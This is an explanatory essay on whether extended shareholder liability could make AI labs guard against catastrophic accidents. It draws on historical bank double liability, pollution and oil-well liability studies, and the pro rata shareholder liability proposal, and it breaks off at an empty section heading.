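Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term bond yields fell on average after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If investors had become more afraid of extinction, or more confident of very rapid growth, yields should have risen. The falls suggest that investors expected slower growth or considered extreme outcomes less likely. But the study covered only a few releases, and bond traders may not have been thinking about extinction.

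Even investors who were convinced that extinction was coming would have trouble moving interest rates. The obvious way to profit would be to borrow money and spend it now, but lenders would limit how much they could borrow. The investors would also become poorer each year that extinction did not happen, and they could not collect any gains if it did.

Prices could be more useful for disasters that leave banks and courts working. Someone who expected an AI accident to cause a stock market crash could buy options that pay out when share prices fall, but the price of those options would also depend on the risk of wars, pandemics and ordinary recessions, so it would not isolate the risk from AI. A catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could be tied to a particular kind of AI accident. The extra interest buyers demanded would then give a rough upper estimate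 of how likely they thought that accident was, since they would want more than enough to cover their expected losses.

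## Did bank shareholders and managers take less risk when they could lose more than their stake?

They probably did, although the effect seems to have been moderate and some studies find none. Banks offer the best evidence because some bank shareholders had limited liability for much of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while others, sometimes just across a state line, owed more money if their bank failed. Nobody can make this comparison for AI labs because their shareholders all have limited liability.

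### How double liability worked

Under double liability, the shareholders of a failed bank lost their investment and could also owe up to the par value of their shares, the face value printed on the certificate. Someone with ten shares of $100 par value could owe up to $1,000 on top of losing the shares. Congress imposed this rule in 1864 on national banks, which had federal charters. Banks with state charters followed state law. By 1930, most states had double liability and the rest had ordinary limited liability, which banking historians call single liability.

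Despite its name, double liability increased what a typical state bank's shareholders could lose by only about half. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, note that the par value of a state bank's shares was on average only about half of its capital, because banks also kept past profits. A typical bank therefore had about $200 of shareholders' money for every $100 of par value. Double liability made shareholders liable for another $100, so they could lose $300 instead of $200.

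When a national bank failed, an official called a receiver sold its assets, paid its creditors and billed the shareholders for some or all of the shortfall. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) describes how the courts dealt with shareholders' attempts to avoid paying. An insider who transferred shares to a penniless friend shortly before the failure still had to pay. A shareholder who owed $100 and had a $100 deposit in the same bank could not use the deposit to cancel the debt. If a holding company owned the shares, the holding company's own shareholders had to pay. A similar rule for AI labs would extend liability beyond Google to the people who own it.

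### What receivers collected, and why Congress dropped the rule

Receivers of national banks billed shareholders for $181 million and collected $95 million, or 52%, according to Tufts and Tufts. The share collected ranged from 16% in the District of Columbia to 85% in Delaware. Creditors without collateral, mostly depositors, recovered 63 cents on the dollar, of which about 10 cents came from shareholders. If every shareholder had paid in full, these creditors would have recovered only about 72 cents.

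Double liability may have done more good at banks that never failed. Of the 14,394 national banks chartered by 1937, 5,907 closed voluntarily. The managers often owned many of the shares and knew the state of the loans, so they had good reason to close a weakening bank while it could still repay everyone. But banks also closed because they were unprofitable or wanted a different charter, so the total does not show how many closed because of double liability.

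The Depression ended double liability. Thousands of shareholders received bills just when they had lost money on everything else, and many had never helped run the bank. Their anger became a political movement. Congress introduced federal deposit insurance, which protected depositors more reliably. It also let national banks issue new shares without double liability from 1933 and remove it from existing shares from July 1937. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, whose 1992 history of double liability is the standard account, argue that this was a mistake and that double liability had worked better than the insurance that replaced it.

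### Did stricter liability make banks more cautious?

*The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) found that between 1900 and 1915, banks with stricter liability held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and the value of their assets and shares fluctuated less. They were also less likely to move into riskier investments when they lost money. This last result matters because shareholders are most tempted to gamble when they have little left to lose. However, the sample contained only 84 listed banks from California, Illinois and Missouri, and it is hard to separate the effect of liability rules from other differences among the three states.

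Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared whole states from 1892 to 1930. In ordinary times, states with single liability had more bank failures, which suggests that double liability reduced risk. In widespread crises, especially in 1930, those states had fewer failures. One possible reason is that states with a history of financial trouble were more likely to adopt double liability, which would make the rule look less effective than it was.

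Other studies suggest that banks took more risk when their shareholders were more liable. Aldunate and colleagues report that Calomiris and Wilson (2004) studied about 40 listed New York City banks between 1929 and 1933 and found that the assets of those with limited liability fluctuated less. Howard Bodenhorn found in *Double Liability at Early American Banks* that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after their shareholders became more liable.

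Depositors' behavior may explain Bodenhorn's result. If shareholders will cover part of any loss, depositors have less reason to watch the bank or to withdraw their money at the first bad news, and the bank can borrow more easily. Anderson, Barth and Choi argue in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (2018) that this weaker discipline from depositors could cancel out the caution that double liability encourages in shareholders.

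They tested the idea in New York, where state banks had double liability, and New Jersey, where they had single liability. Within each state they compared state banks with national banks, which had double liability everywhere, and they used only members of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so that all the banks followed similar rules. They found no significant difference in how much cash or capital the banks held before the Depression. During the Depression, single-liability banks lost an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months, evidently because depositors paid attention to who would cover their losses.

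But cash and capital reflect only part of a bank's risk. Two banks with the same amounts of both could hold loans of very different risk, and balance sheets of the period often combined all loans and securities into one figure. The lack of a difference before 1929 is therefore only weak evidence that double liability failed to make banks more careful.

### Neighboring banks in the Great Depression

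Aldunate and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden risk by counting the banks that got into trouble. They collected records on about 4,200 state banks and compared six states with single liability to neighboring states with double liability. For example, they matched Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia. They compared banks of similar size in the same Federal Reserve district, in places where national banks had failed at similar rates.

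Between the end of 1928 and February 1933, just under 29% of the double-liability banks got into serious trouble, compared with about 37% of the single-liability banks, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. The rate was lower for double-liability banks in all eight pairs of areas. The table gives the breakdown.

| What happened to the bank | Double-liability banks | Difference at single-liability banks |
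| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed permanently | About 15% | +3.1 points |
| Taken over by another bank | About 9% | +5.9 points |
| Closed temporarily | 3.3% | −0.9 points |
| Raised new capital after losses | 2.1% | +0.7 points |

Most of the gap comes from takeovers, which were usually a sign of trouble during the Depression, though they aren't always. Of the takeovers with usable records, 84% involved writing down the banks' capital.

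Double liability brought in money only after a bank had failed, so it could not directly keep the bank solvent, as more capital could. The gap must therefore come from how people behaved. Managers may have made safer loans, or depositors may have been less likely to panic. Aldunate and colleagues favor the first explanation. In the official records, unpaid loans contributed the most to the extra permanent closures, while heavy withdrawals contributed only about 30% as much. Bank runs also tend to close a bank within days, which leaves little time to arrange a takeover.

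That reply is reasonable but not conclusive. A bank that is steadily losing deposits will sell its best assets first, so an official who arrives later will find mostly bad loans. Some of the benefit of double liability could therefore have come from depositors being less likely to withdraw their money.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the comparison covers only twelve states. If the liability rule made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 3% of the time. Using national banks to adjust for local economic conditions raised the estimate to 10 points but made it less precise, and the probability of a gap that large appearing by chance was 10.5%. Adjusting for other differences in state banking rules reduced the estimate to 6.3 points. If the main estimate is right, raising shareholders' possible loss by about half cut the number of troubled banks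 by a fifth to a quarter.

### Bankers who married after a change in the law

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers whose personal exposure differed because of when they had married. Under the older law, much of a wife's property passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it. New England states changed this in the nineteenth century, but only for couples who married afterwards.

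Suppose a banker has $10,000, his wife has inherited another $10,000, and his bank's failure leaves him owing $15,000. If they married before the law changed, creditors could take the full $15,000, leaving the household with $5,000. If they married after it changed, creditors could take only his $10,000, leaving the household with her $10,000. The banker who married later has less to lose from a failure, even if the two men work at similar banks in the same town.

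Between 1867 and 1880, banks run by men who had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital, and made more risky and fraudulent loans, than banks run by men who had married before it. They were also slower to admit losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873.

Men with later wedding dates were probably younger, and younger bankers might take more risks under any law. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which age alone would not easily explain. This is the most convincing banking study of whether personal liability changes behavior, because few people choose a wedding date based on the risk of a bank failure. But it covers small banks in one region, and it examines the people who approved the loans, so it does not show that passive shareholders would have behaved the same way.

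### The City of Glasgow Bank

Many British banks went further than double liability and made their shareholders liable without limit. One of them, the City of Glasgow Bank, collapsed in October 1878 after its directors lent enormous sums to a few failing businesses and hid the losses with false accounts.

The bank was more than £5 million short, and its shareholders had paid in £1 million. The liquidators first demanded £500 for every £100 of stock, which would have nearly filled the gap if everyone had paid. Most shareholders could not, and because liability was joint and several, those with money left had to cover what the others owed. The liquidators then demanded another £2,250 per £100 of stock. The depositors got all their money back, but only about 250 of the roughly 1,800 shareholders were still solvent at the end. Some of those ruined were trustees who had held the stock for other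 people, and the House of Lords ruled that they were personally liable.

Unlimited liability protected depositors in this case, but it did not make the bank safe. The directors were themselves shareholders and stood to lose everything, yet they kept lending to the same borrowers, probably because admitting the losses would have ruined them immediately. The ordinary shareholders had a strong reason to stop them, but the accounts they were reading were false. Several of the bank's leaders went to prison.

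Richard Grossman and Masami Imai compared British banks from 1878 to 1912 in *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I*, and found that those whose shareholders were liable for more appeared to take less risk. But banks had some choice over how much liability to impose on their shareholders, and a cautious bank could offer its depositors a large guarantee at little cost to those shareholders. The pattern may therefore partly reflect cautious banks choosing greater liability.

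After 1878, most unlimited banks switched to a fixed additional liability, so shareholders knew in advance the most they could owe. Carney notes that in the 1960s some British banks still had shares with uncalled capital, which shareholders had promised but not yet paid.

### Owner-managers or passive shareholders?

The evidence is much stronger for people who ran banks than for people who just owned shares in them. The New England study covers only managers. The Depression study covers all shareholders, but bank directors had to own shares in their own banks and often owned many, so double liability put their personal wealth at risk too. Managers who closed national banks before the banks failed also had their own wealth at risk through double liability.

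Passive shareholders could have helped by questioning the managers or selling their shares. *Bank Risk and the Democratization of Stockholding* (2021) suggests that double liability may have pushed large shareholders to watch their banks more closely. It also explains that historians have hardly been able to study individual shareholders over time because few records of them survive from the early 1900s. Some historians think double liability worked less well in the 1920s, when ownership spread to many small investors. This would fit the idea that it worked mainly through insiders, but banking also changed in other ways that decade.

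Greater liability could also have changed who was willing to own a bank. Martin Van Buren, a governor of New York who later became president, warned that double liability would attract shareholders of "low character," since people with money to lose would stay away. Aldunate and colleagues cite several studies of historical shareholders that do not support this fear. Bodenhorn did find that banks with double liability tended to have fewer, larger shareholdings, which may have made it easier for owners to supervise managers.

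### Would the same thing happen at an AI lab?

When a bank failed, the people who lost money were mostly its depositors, who had chosen the bank and could withdraw their money. The main reason to doubt that double liability made banks safer is that depositors who felt better protected may have watched their banks less closely and let them take more risk. Strangers injured by an AI model cannot supervise a lab in this way, so promising them more compensation would not make them less watchful. In this respect, extra liability might work better for AI than it did for banks.

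The size of the possible loss suggests the opposite. A bank's depositors cannot lose more than they deposited, and shareholders' money covered about 18% of the average state bank's assets in 1928. Double liability raised the most shareholders could lose to about 27% of assets. In the example of the $1.5 trillion lab and the $10 trillion accident, shareholders already bear 15% of the harm, not far below the 18% at single-liability banks. But very few banks lost everything they owned, so shareholders could cover a large part of a typical shortfall, whereas a catastrophic AI accident might leave $8.5 trillion unpaid.

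Copying the old rule word for word would also achieve nothing, because many American companies now set par value at a hundredth of a cent. At that figure, the par value of Anthropic's 13.37 billion shares would total about $1.3 million. A modern version would need another measure, such as the market value of the shares before the accident. The lab's shareholders could then lose $3 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion. They would pay up to $3 billion a year to remove a 0.1% annual risk of the accident, so they would still reject the $5 billion precaution. If courts collected only 52% of the extra money, as receivers did from the shareholders of national banks, the most they would pay would be about $2.3 billion a year.

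Romano, Enriques and Macey (2020), in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions*, propose reviving extra liability for shareholders of the largest financial companies. Shareholders would owe a fixed additional amount, larger for companies whose failure would do more damage to the financial system. The plan aims to offset the temptation to take risks that government bailouts create. They accept a similar limit, since they think no liability rule could make shareholders bear all the harm from such a failure and that trying to do so would be undesirable.

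Bank failures were also common enough for shareholders to take the threat seriously. About 15% of the double-liability banks in the Depression study closed permanently within about four years. If receivers collected about half of what they asked for, an extra $100 of liability cost a shareholder around $2 a year on average, though few people would have expected that much in 1928. With a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident and the same collection rate, an extra $100 of liability would cost the lab's shareholders about 5 cents a year, which they could easily ignore, particularly if they thought the true risk was lower.

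Bank managers could usually see trouble coming when borrowers missed payments, and they could close the bank in time to repay everyone. An AI accident might come with much less warning, and closing the lab would not recover a dangerous model once criminals had stolen it.

Receivers collected only about half of what they asked bank shareholders to pay, even though many shareholders were local people they could find. Among an AI lab's shareholders, Amazon and Google would be easier to find and far richer, but the savers behind index funds and foreign investment funds would be harder to reach. If a $10 trillion accident wiped $5 trillion off the value of other companies, many of the lab's shareholders would owe money just after losing a large part of their savings, as bank shareholders did in the Depression. Congress abandoned double liability after that, and legislators might do the same after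 an AI disaster.

The founders and executives who decide when to release a model are the closest counterparts to the New England bankers. But an Anthropic founder with about $20 billion of stock could lose that much even with limited liability. If that founder had another $200 million elsewhere, full personal liability would raise the possible loss by only 1%. Personal liability would make a larger difference to a founder who had sold most of their stock, or to an executive with a large fortune from an earlier company and a small stake in the lab.

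## Do companies shielded from liability cause more harm?

Companies shielded from liability usually do cause more harm in the industries that economists have studied, although most of the extra harm comes from companies that were already short of money. The studies mainly cover toxic waste, workplace chemicals and oil wells. They are more relevant to AI accidents than the banking studies are, because a landfill's neighbors, unlike a bank's depositors, did not choose to deal with the company.

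### Moving dangerous work into small companies

A rich company can sometimes avoid paying for a hazard by leaving the dangerous part of its business to a poorer one. In 1973, Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it, because by then the company was worth only $32.

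Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, asked whether large companies commonly avoided liability by leaving dangerous work to small ones. They focused on hazards that cause disease long after exposure. Companies have a strong reason to avoid paying large damages, and the delay gives them time to do so. A small contractor could pay out its profits and close before its workers fell ill. They studied small companies entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed, and linked the new rules to substantial changes in how many entered risky industries. They concluded that large companies were probably shedding dangerous work. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found that where workers' exposure to hazardous materials could lead to lawsuits, companies did fewer stages of production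 themselves and small firms produced more.

Other changes could explain part of this pattern. Federal regulation of workplace safety and pollution also expanded in the 1970s, and inspectors may have been less likely to notice small companies. Counting new companies also doesn't show that more people were hurt, since a specialist might handle a chemical more safely than the company that hired it.

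Alberini and Austin studied chemical spills reported to the EPA from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleanup costs rose from 27 to 40. A simple comparison did not show that strict liability made spills less severe. But states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it, and once Alberini and Austin adjusted for this, it did seem to reduce severity. This result is less certain because it depends on the adjustment. They also found signs that companies were moving riskier production to smaller firms.

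### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court decided when a parent company must pay to clean up pollution from a subsidiary that cannot afford to. The federal Superfund law makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site liable. The Court held that a parent is liable as an owner only if a court has grounds to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status ("piercing the veil"), usually because of fraud or a similar abuse. The parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and supervising its finances are not enough.

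Federal appeals courts had disagreed about this. Courts covering about half of the country's reporting plants had held parents liable for controlling a subsidiary, or even for having the power to control it. The other courts had already required veil piercing. *Bestfoods* therefore gave parents more protection in the first group's areas and changed little elsewhere.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared the amount of toxic waste that plants in the two groups of areas put into the ground between 1994 and 2003. Their main estimates compare plants with the same parent in the same year and allow for trends in each chemical.

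After the decision, ground pollution rose by 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The increase was about 17% at plants whose parents were listed on a stock market. The plants also became about 15–17% less likely to improve their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment hardly changed, so they seem to have polluted more because they took less care, not because they were making more.

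The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. This fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. The increase was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose most when the share price became more volatile, as the value of stock options does.

Plants without a parent company showed no increase in the same areas, which is evidence against a regional boom or a change in local attitudes as the cause. When Akey and Appel combined plants that did similar work for the same parent, the increase was smaller but did not disappear, so parents moving chemicals between those plants might explain some of it but not all. The EPA may also have pursued weak subsidiaries less often once it could no longer expect their parents to pay, and this explanation is harder to rule out.

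The 5–9% figure also does not mean exactly 5–9% more pounds of waste, because Akey and Appel measured the increase against the average of a logarithm and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution.

Investors seem to have valued the protection. After the Court heard arguments in March 1998, shares in the parent companies with the most to gain rose by roughly 1% relative to the others. They did not react to the decision in June, perhaps because investors had already guessed the outcome.

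Each parent in the study held at least half of its subsidiary's votes, so it could decide how much the subsidiary spent on equipment. Amazon and Google don't have that power over Anthropic, so the study is more relevant to an AI lab that a larger company runs as a subsidiary.

### Texas drillers who had to post bonds

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater or leak methane. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the state is left with an unplugged "orphan well."

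In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond, a guarantee that someone else will pay if the producer fails to clean up. The requirement took effect as each producer renewed its annual license between March 2002 and February 2003. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this timing to measure the law's effects. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not delay buying a bond by choosing a later one.

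Many small producers left the industry, while the largest carried on as before. The table gives Boomhower's estimates for producers already active before 1997.

| Size of producer | Left in the year before the requirement | Left in its first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

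*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that when drillers had to hold a bond, the small ones with the worst environmental records left the industry. Output from the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5%. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better records. Some expensive production stopped, but it may have been doing more harm than it was worth.

After the requirement, producers that left the industry abandoned a total of about three wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, and small drillers accounted for the improvement. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs.

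Oil prices or new technology might have made drilling safer everywhere, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana. This comparison gave an estimated 51% fall in blowouts, though the figure is less precise. The other rules Texas introduced at about the same time were mostly procedural. But the blowout records cover the whole state, so they don't show whether the drillers who had been avoiding liability caused the improvement.

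The insurer that issues a bond can also screen a producer by checking its record, and can charge more for a bad record or refuse to deal with the producer. The Texas results reflect both this screening and greater liability, so unlimited liability for shareholders might not have worked as well.

### Selling old wells to weaker companies

Bonds did not solve the problem permanently. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year of the pandemic, which led to many abandoned wells. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that analysts and environmental advocates have also heard claims that companies keep old wells barely producing so that they don't have to plug them.

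Companies can also avoid the bill for plugging a well by selling it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, and the lowest-earning wells often went to companies with little revenue. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026) found that, among wells that had stopped producing, those that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The gap was about 9 points between wells that large companies had sold to small ones and wells that large companies had kept.

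Many of these sales may have been innocent, since a small company with low overheads might make money from a well that a large company would close. The wells that changed hands did keep producing about as much as others. Lower costs don't as easily explain why a buyer would leave a dead well unplugged. But sellers may have got rid of the wells that were hardest to plug, in which case some would have stayed open whoever owned them.

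### Where are the unpaid victims?

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, argues that limited liability is a "phantom problem" because few victims have unpaid awards. There should be many if companies often caused more harm than they could pay for. Insurers, lenders and managers have reasons to stop a company from running up damages it can't pay, and Schley thinks this also protects people who have no dealings with the company. Schley also points out that share prices in California did not rise when the state introduced limited liability around 1931. They should have risen if companies could now push costs onto other people.

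The evidence from California is weaker than it looks. Lenders who could no longer collect from shareholders would have charged companies more, which could have cancelled out much of the shareholders' gain. The stock market crash of 1929 would also have made a small effect very hard to detect. In 1998, shares in the parent companies with the most to gain from *Bestfoods* did rise.

Many companies have run out of money before paying for the pollution they caused. After a fish kill in 1989, officials in Virginia traced widespread contamination to the Kim-Stan landfill, which owed $1.5 million in fines but filed for bankruptcy and paid $100,000. Akey and Appel list EPA claims against much larger companies: $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of what it had claimed.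 More than 260 American oil producers filed for bankruptcy over about six years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcies Fueling Environmental Crisis at Abandoned Oil Wells* (2021), and many distressed companies left governments to do the cleanup.

Injured people were among the unpaid creditors in these cases, though Schley could reply that the creditor was usually a government. Asbestos victims received only 5.1% of their claims from Manville's fund, and the families suing Character.AI may not be paid in full either.

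Some unpaid victims never appear in court records, because a lawyer who is paid only out of a successful claim has little reason to sue a company with no money. Hiller, who studied the asbestos litigation, explains that when a disease takes a long time to appear and has several possible causes, powerful companies can postpone liability and sometimes escape it. But Hiller also thought a company as large as Manville could potentially compensate people who fell ill many years later.

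Schley's case is stronger on the size of the problem, because an unpaid cleanup bill can be much larger than the harm the wells cause. According to state figures in ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, plugging and cleaning up the country's unplugged wells would cost $151.3 billion if governments had to do it. But *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), which examined federal spending in six states, found that the cost of cleanup exceeded the benefits for most wells, although choosing the wells better could change that.

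### Does limited liability cost a fifth of the economy?

In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) takes the opposite view from Schley and argues that the people who control companies should pay for the companies' torts. The abstract gives an estimate that the risks companies push onto others cost the American economy 20% of its annual output, but not the estimate's source or method.

A fifth of American output is about $6 trillion a year, or about 40 times the entire $151.3 billion bill for the country's oil and gas wells. Other industries also do harm, but they would have to do an enormous amount to reach that figure.

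An estimate this large may include harm that has little to do with limited liability. A solvent company pays nothing for pollution that the law allows, or for an illness that nobody can trace to it, and making its shareholders liable would not change that. Unpaid damages also differ from economic loss. In the earlier example of the $1.5 trillion lab, unpaid damages average $8.5 billion a year, but the lab's refusal to buy the precaution costs society a net $5 billion a year. The 20% figure is therefore a poor basis for policy unless the method behind it is much better than the abstract suggests.

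### From oil wells to a $10 trillion accident

Frontier labs are far richer than the companies in these studies, but incentives depend on how a company's wealth compares with the harm it could do. Two-fifths of Texas producers had revenue of less than about $86,000 a year, so the bill for plugging a single well could easily ruin them. The $1.5 trillion lab would be in much the same position after a $10 trillion accident, since it could cover at most 15% of the harm. For a $100 billion accident, it would be more like the largest fifth of Texas producers, which could already pay for the damage they did and hardly reacted to the bond requirement. The studies therefore give little reason to expect limited liability to make a rich lab careless about ordinary accidents, but they do suggest that it would weaken the lab's incentive to prevent harm several times larger than its own value.

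That conclusion assumes that the lab's managers take the danger seriously. Managers who thought there was no chance of a $10 trillion AI accident would behave the same way under either rule. A Texas producer knows that every well will need plugging one day, but nobody knows the yearly chance of such an accident. If it were 0.1%, not having to pay the excess damages would be worth about 8% of the lab's value to its shareholders, at a 7% discount rate. That is far more than the 1% or so that investors seem to have gained from *Bestfoods*. If the chance were 0.01%, the benefit would be about 0.8%.

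Chemical companies and drillers also knew how to do less harm. They could buy better equipment or plug their wells, and inspectors could check whether they had. An AI lab might be willing to spend billions on preventing a catastrophe without knowing which measures would work. A 5–9% rise in toxic waste therefore doesn't show how much limited liability raises the risk from AI. Labs also may not become steadily safer as they grow richer. Alberini and Austin note that when the size of the damage is uncertain, economic theory does not clearly predict that wealthier companies take more care.

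The closest match to the small Texas drillers is a startup that builds a risky product on another company's model. Training a frontier model costs far too much for a company like Life Sciences Products, but using one can be cheap. If courts made the labs pay for more of the harm their models did, a lab might stop offering medical advice or automated hacking tests and instead sell model access to small companies that offer them. This would protect the lab only if courts held the small company responsible instead of the lab. Ringleb and Wiggins's evidence suggests that some of this work would move to small companies, and the Texas evidence suggests that those with little to lose would do it less carefully.

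## How would pro rata shareholder liability work, and could it be enforced?

Under pro rata shareholder liability, each shareholder owes a share of the unpaid damages equal to the fraction of the company they hold. If a company's assets and insurance fall $200 million short of what it owes its victims, someone with 5% of the shares owes $10 million. The best-known case for this rule is *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), in which the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued that the rule would make companies take into account the harm they do to strangers without damaging the stock market. Their main critics focused on whether courts could collect the money.

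### What shareholders would owe

Pro rata liability would cover only torts. Limited liability would still protect shareholders against banks and suppliers, who can charge for the risk. In doubtful cases, Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether the victim could have judged the risk beforehand and turned it down. A hospital that bought an AI system after clear warnings might have only a contract claim against the lab. If criminals used the lab's model to attack the hospital, patients harmed by the attack would have a tort claim.

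Shareholders would pay only after the company's own money and insurance had run out. Lenders and suppliers would collect from the company before tort victims did, unless they had agreed otherwise, because only victims could also collect from shareholders. In the earlier example, a lab has $250 billion left and owes victims $1 trillion and suppliers $500 billion. Victims get $167 billion under the current rules. Under the new order they would get nothing from the lab, so they would be worse off unless courts collected at least 17% of the $1 trillion from shareholders.

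The rule would apply only to claims filed about two years or more after its adoption. That would give people time to sell, diversify or insure.

### Which shareholders would pay

Shares change hands, so the rule needs a date that determines which shareholders are liable. Suppose criminals use a lab's model to release a disease in June, the first victims sue in September, and a court rules against the lab four years later. Billing whoever owns the shares on the day of the ruling would be simple, but by then solvent shareholders would have sold or given their shares to people with no assets to collect. Billing those who owned shares when the first victims sued would let shareholders sell between June and September. Billing those who owned shares on the day of the harm would work here, but some harms, such as injuries from asbestos, happen gradually over decades and have no single date.

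Hansmann and Kraakman propose a compromise. Liability would attach to the people who own the shares on the earliest of three dates:

- when victims file their claims
- when the company's managers learn that such claims are very likely
- when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its obligations

In the example, the date would probably fall in June. The company could announce it, or a court could set it later, favoring the earliest plausible day. Anyone who bought shares afterwards would owe nothing for that accident, so trading could resume. Earlier owners would still owe their part after selling, though they might buy retroactive insurance, which covers a past event whose final cost is still unknown. The best-known case followed a fire at an MGM hotel.

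The new owners would then control a company whose worst losses fell on the earlier owners. The new owners might refuse a settlement and gamble on winning in court, so managers would need a legal duty to protect the earlier ones.

The second date could be especially hard to establish at an AI lab. Anthropic has already told investors that AI could be catastrophic, but a general warning is very different from knowing that particular claims are likely. With billions of dollars at stake, lawyers would argue over when a lab's staff understood that reported misuse or a stolen model would lead to mass injury.

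### Why each shareholder would owe only a fraction

Partnerships usually follow a harsher rule, joint and several liability, under which victims can collect the whole sum from any one partner. Hansmann and Kraakman compare the two rules using a hotel company. A wealthy investor owns 5%, and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. If a fire leaves $200 million in claims unpaid, the wealthy investor could owe all of it under joint and several liability. Under the pro rata rule, the investor would owe only $10 million, and the victims would go without most of the other $190 million.

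Joint and several liability is therefore better for these victims, and it gives the wealthy investor a strong reason to make sure the hotel has insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman found the choice difficult for small companies. They preferred the pro rata rule mainly because it suits large public companies much better and a single rule for all companies is simpler.

In a public company, joint and several liability would make the same share worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one. Someone with $1 billion would risk all of it by buying $500 of stock, so the people and funds best able to bear losses would stay away. Shareholders would also have to keep checking whether the others could still pay. Under the pro rata rule, a shareholder's portion of the liability depends only on the number of shares they own. LoPucki, who prefers a different form of liability, credits the pro rata proposal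 with solving both problems.

### The standard defenses of limited liability

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the classic economic defense of limited liability. It argues that limited liability saves investors the cost of watching managers and one another, lets shares trade at a single price, makes diversification safe, and encourages companies to take on risky but worthwhile projects. Most of these arguments are good ones against joint and several liability but much weaker against the pro rata rule.

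Investors who can lose only their stake don't need to watch a company very closely. Under the pro rata rule, they would look more carefully at the company's risks, but would still have no reason to investigate their fellow shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman consider this extra scrutiny an advantage, and expect liability insurers, who already assess such risks, to sell their assessments to investors. AI risks would be harder to assess, because insurers have so few past accidents to learn from.

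Under the pro rata rule, shares could still trade at a single market price, because each share would carry the same expected liability whoever owned it. Investors can infer from that price what others know about the company, and a buyer can use it to take over a badly run company cheaply. But a very large stake in a dangerous company would become riskier, and Hansmann and Kraakman concede that fewer investors might buy enough shares to discipline its managers.

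If any shareholder can be held liable for all of a company's unpaid damages, each new company in a portfolio adds another chance of ruin. The pro rata rule removes that problem because shareholders owe only in proportion to their stake. Suppose an investor puts $100 into each of 100 companies, and one of them causes damages of six times its value. The investor loses the $100 and owes another $500, for a total loss of 6% of the portfolio.

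Easterbrook and Fischel feared that managers would reject good projects to protect shareholders from ruin. If shareholders can still diversify, they have little reason to want managers to do this. They would oppose projects that make money only because strangers bear the losses, which the rule is meant to discourage. Hou warns that greater liability can also shrink useful companies, and suggests that a pro rata rule could impose only part of the extra liability.

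Many people also feel it is unfair to bill small shareholders for decisions they could not control. Hansmann and Kraakman reply with the example of a company that has $2 billion and causes $3 billion of harm. If lack of control excused shareholders from paying the last $1 billion, it would also excuse them from the first $2 billion, and the company would owe nothing. Managers also care about the share price, which would fall if investors expected large bills.

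Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that unlimited liability would frighten ordinary people away from shares altogether. They point out that nearly every adult drives a car, which also exposes them to unlimited damages, and that few buy very high insurance cover. But drivers have some control over their own driving and can draw on long experience of how often people crash.

### $5.67 for every dollar invested

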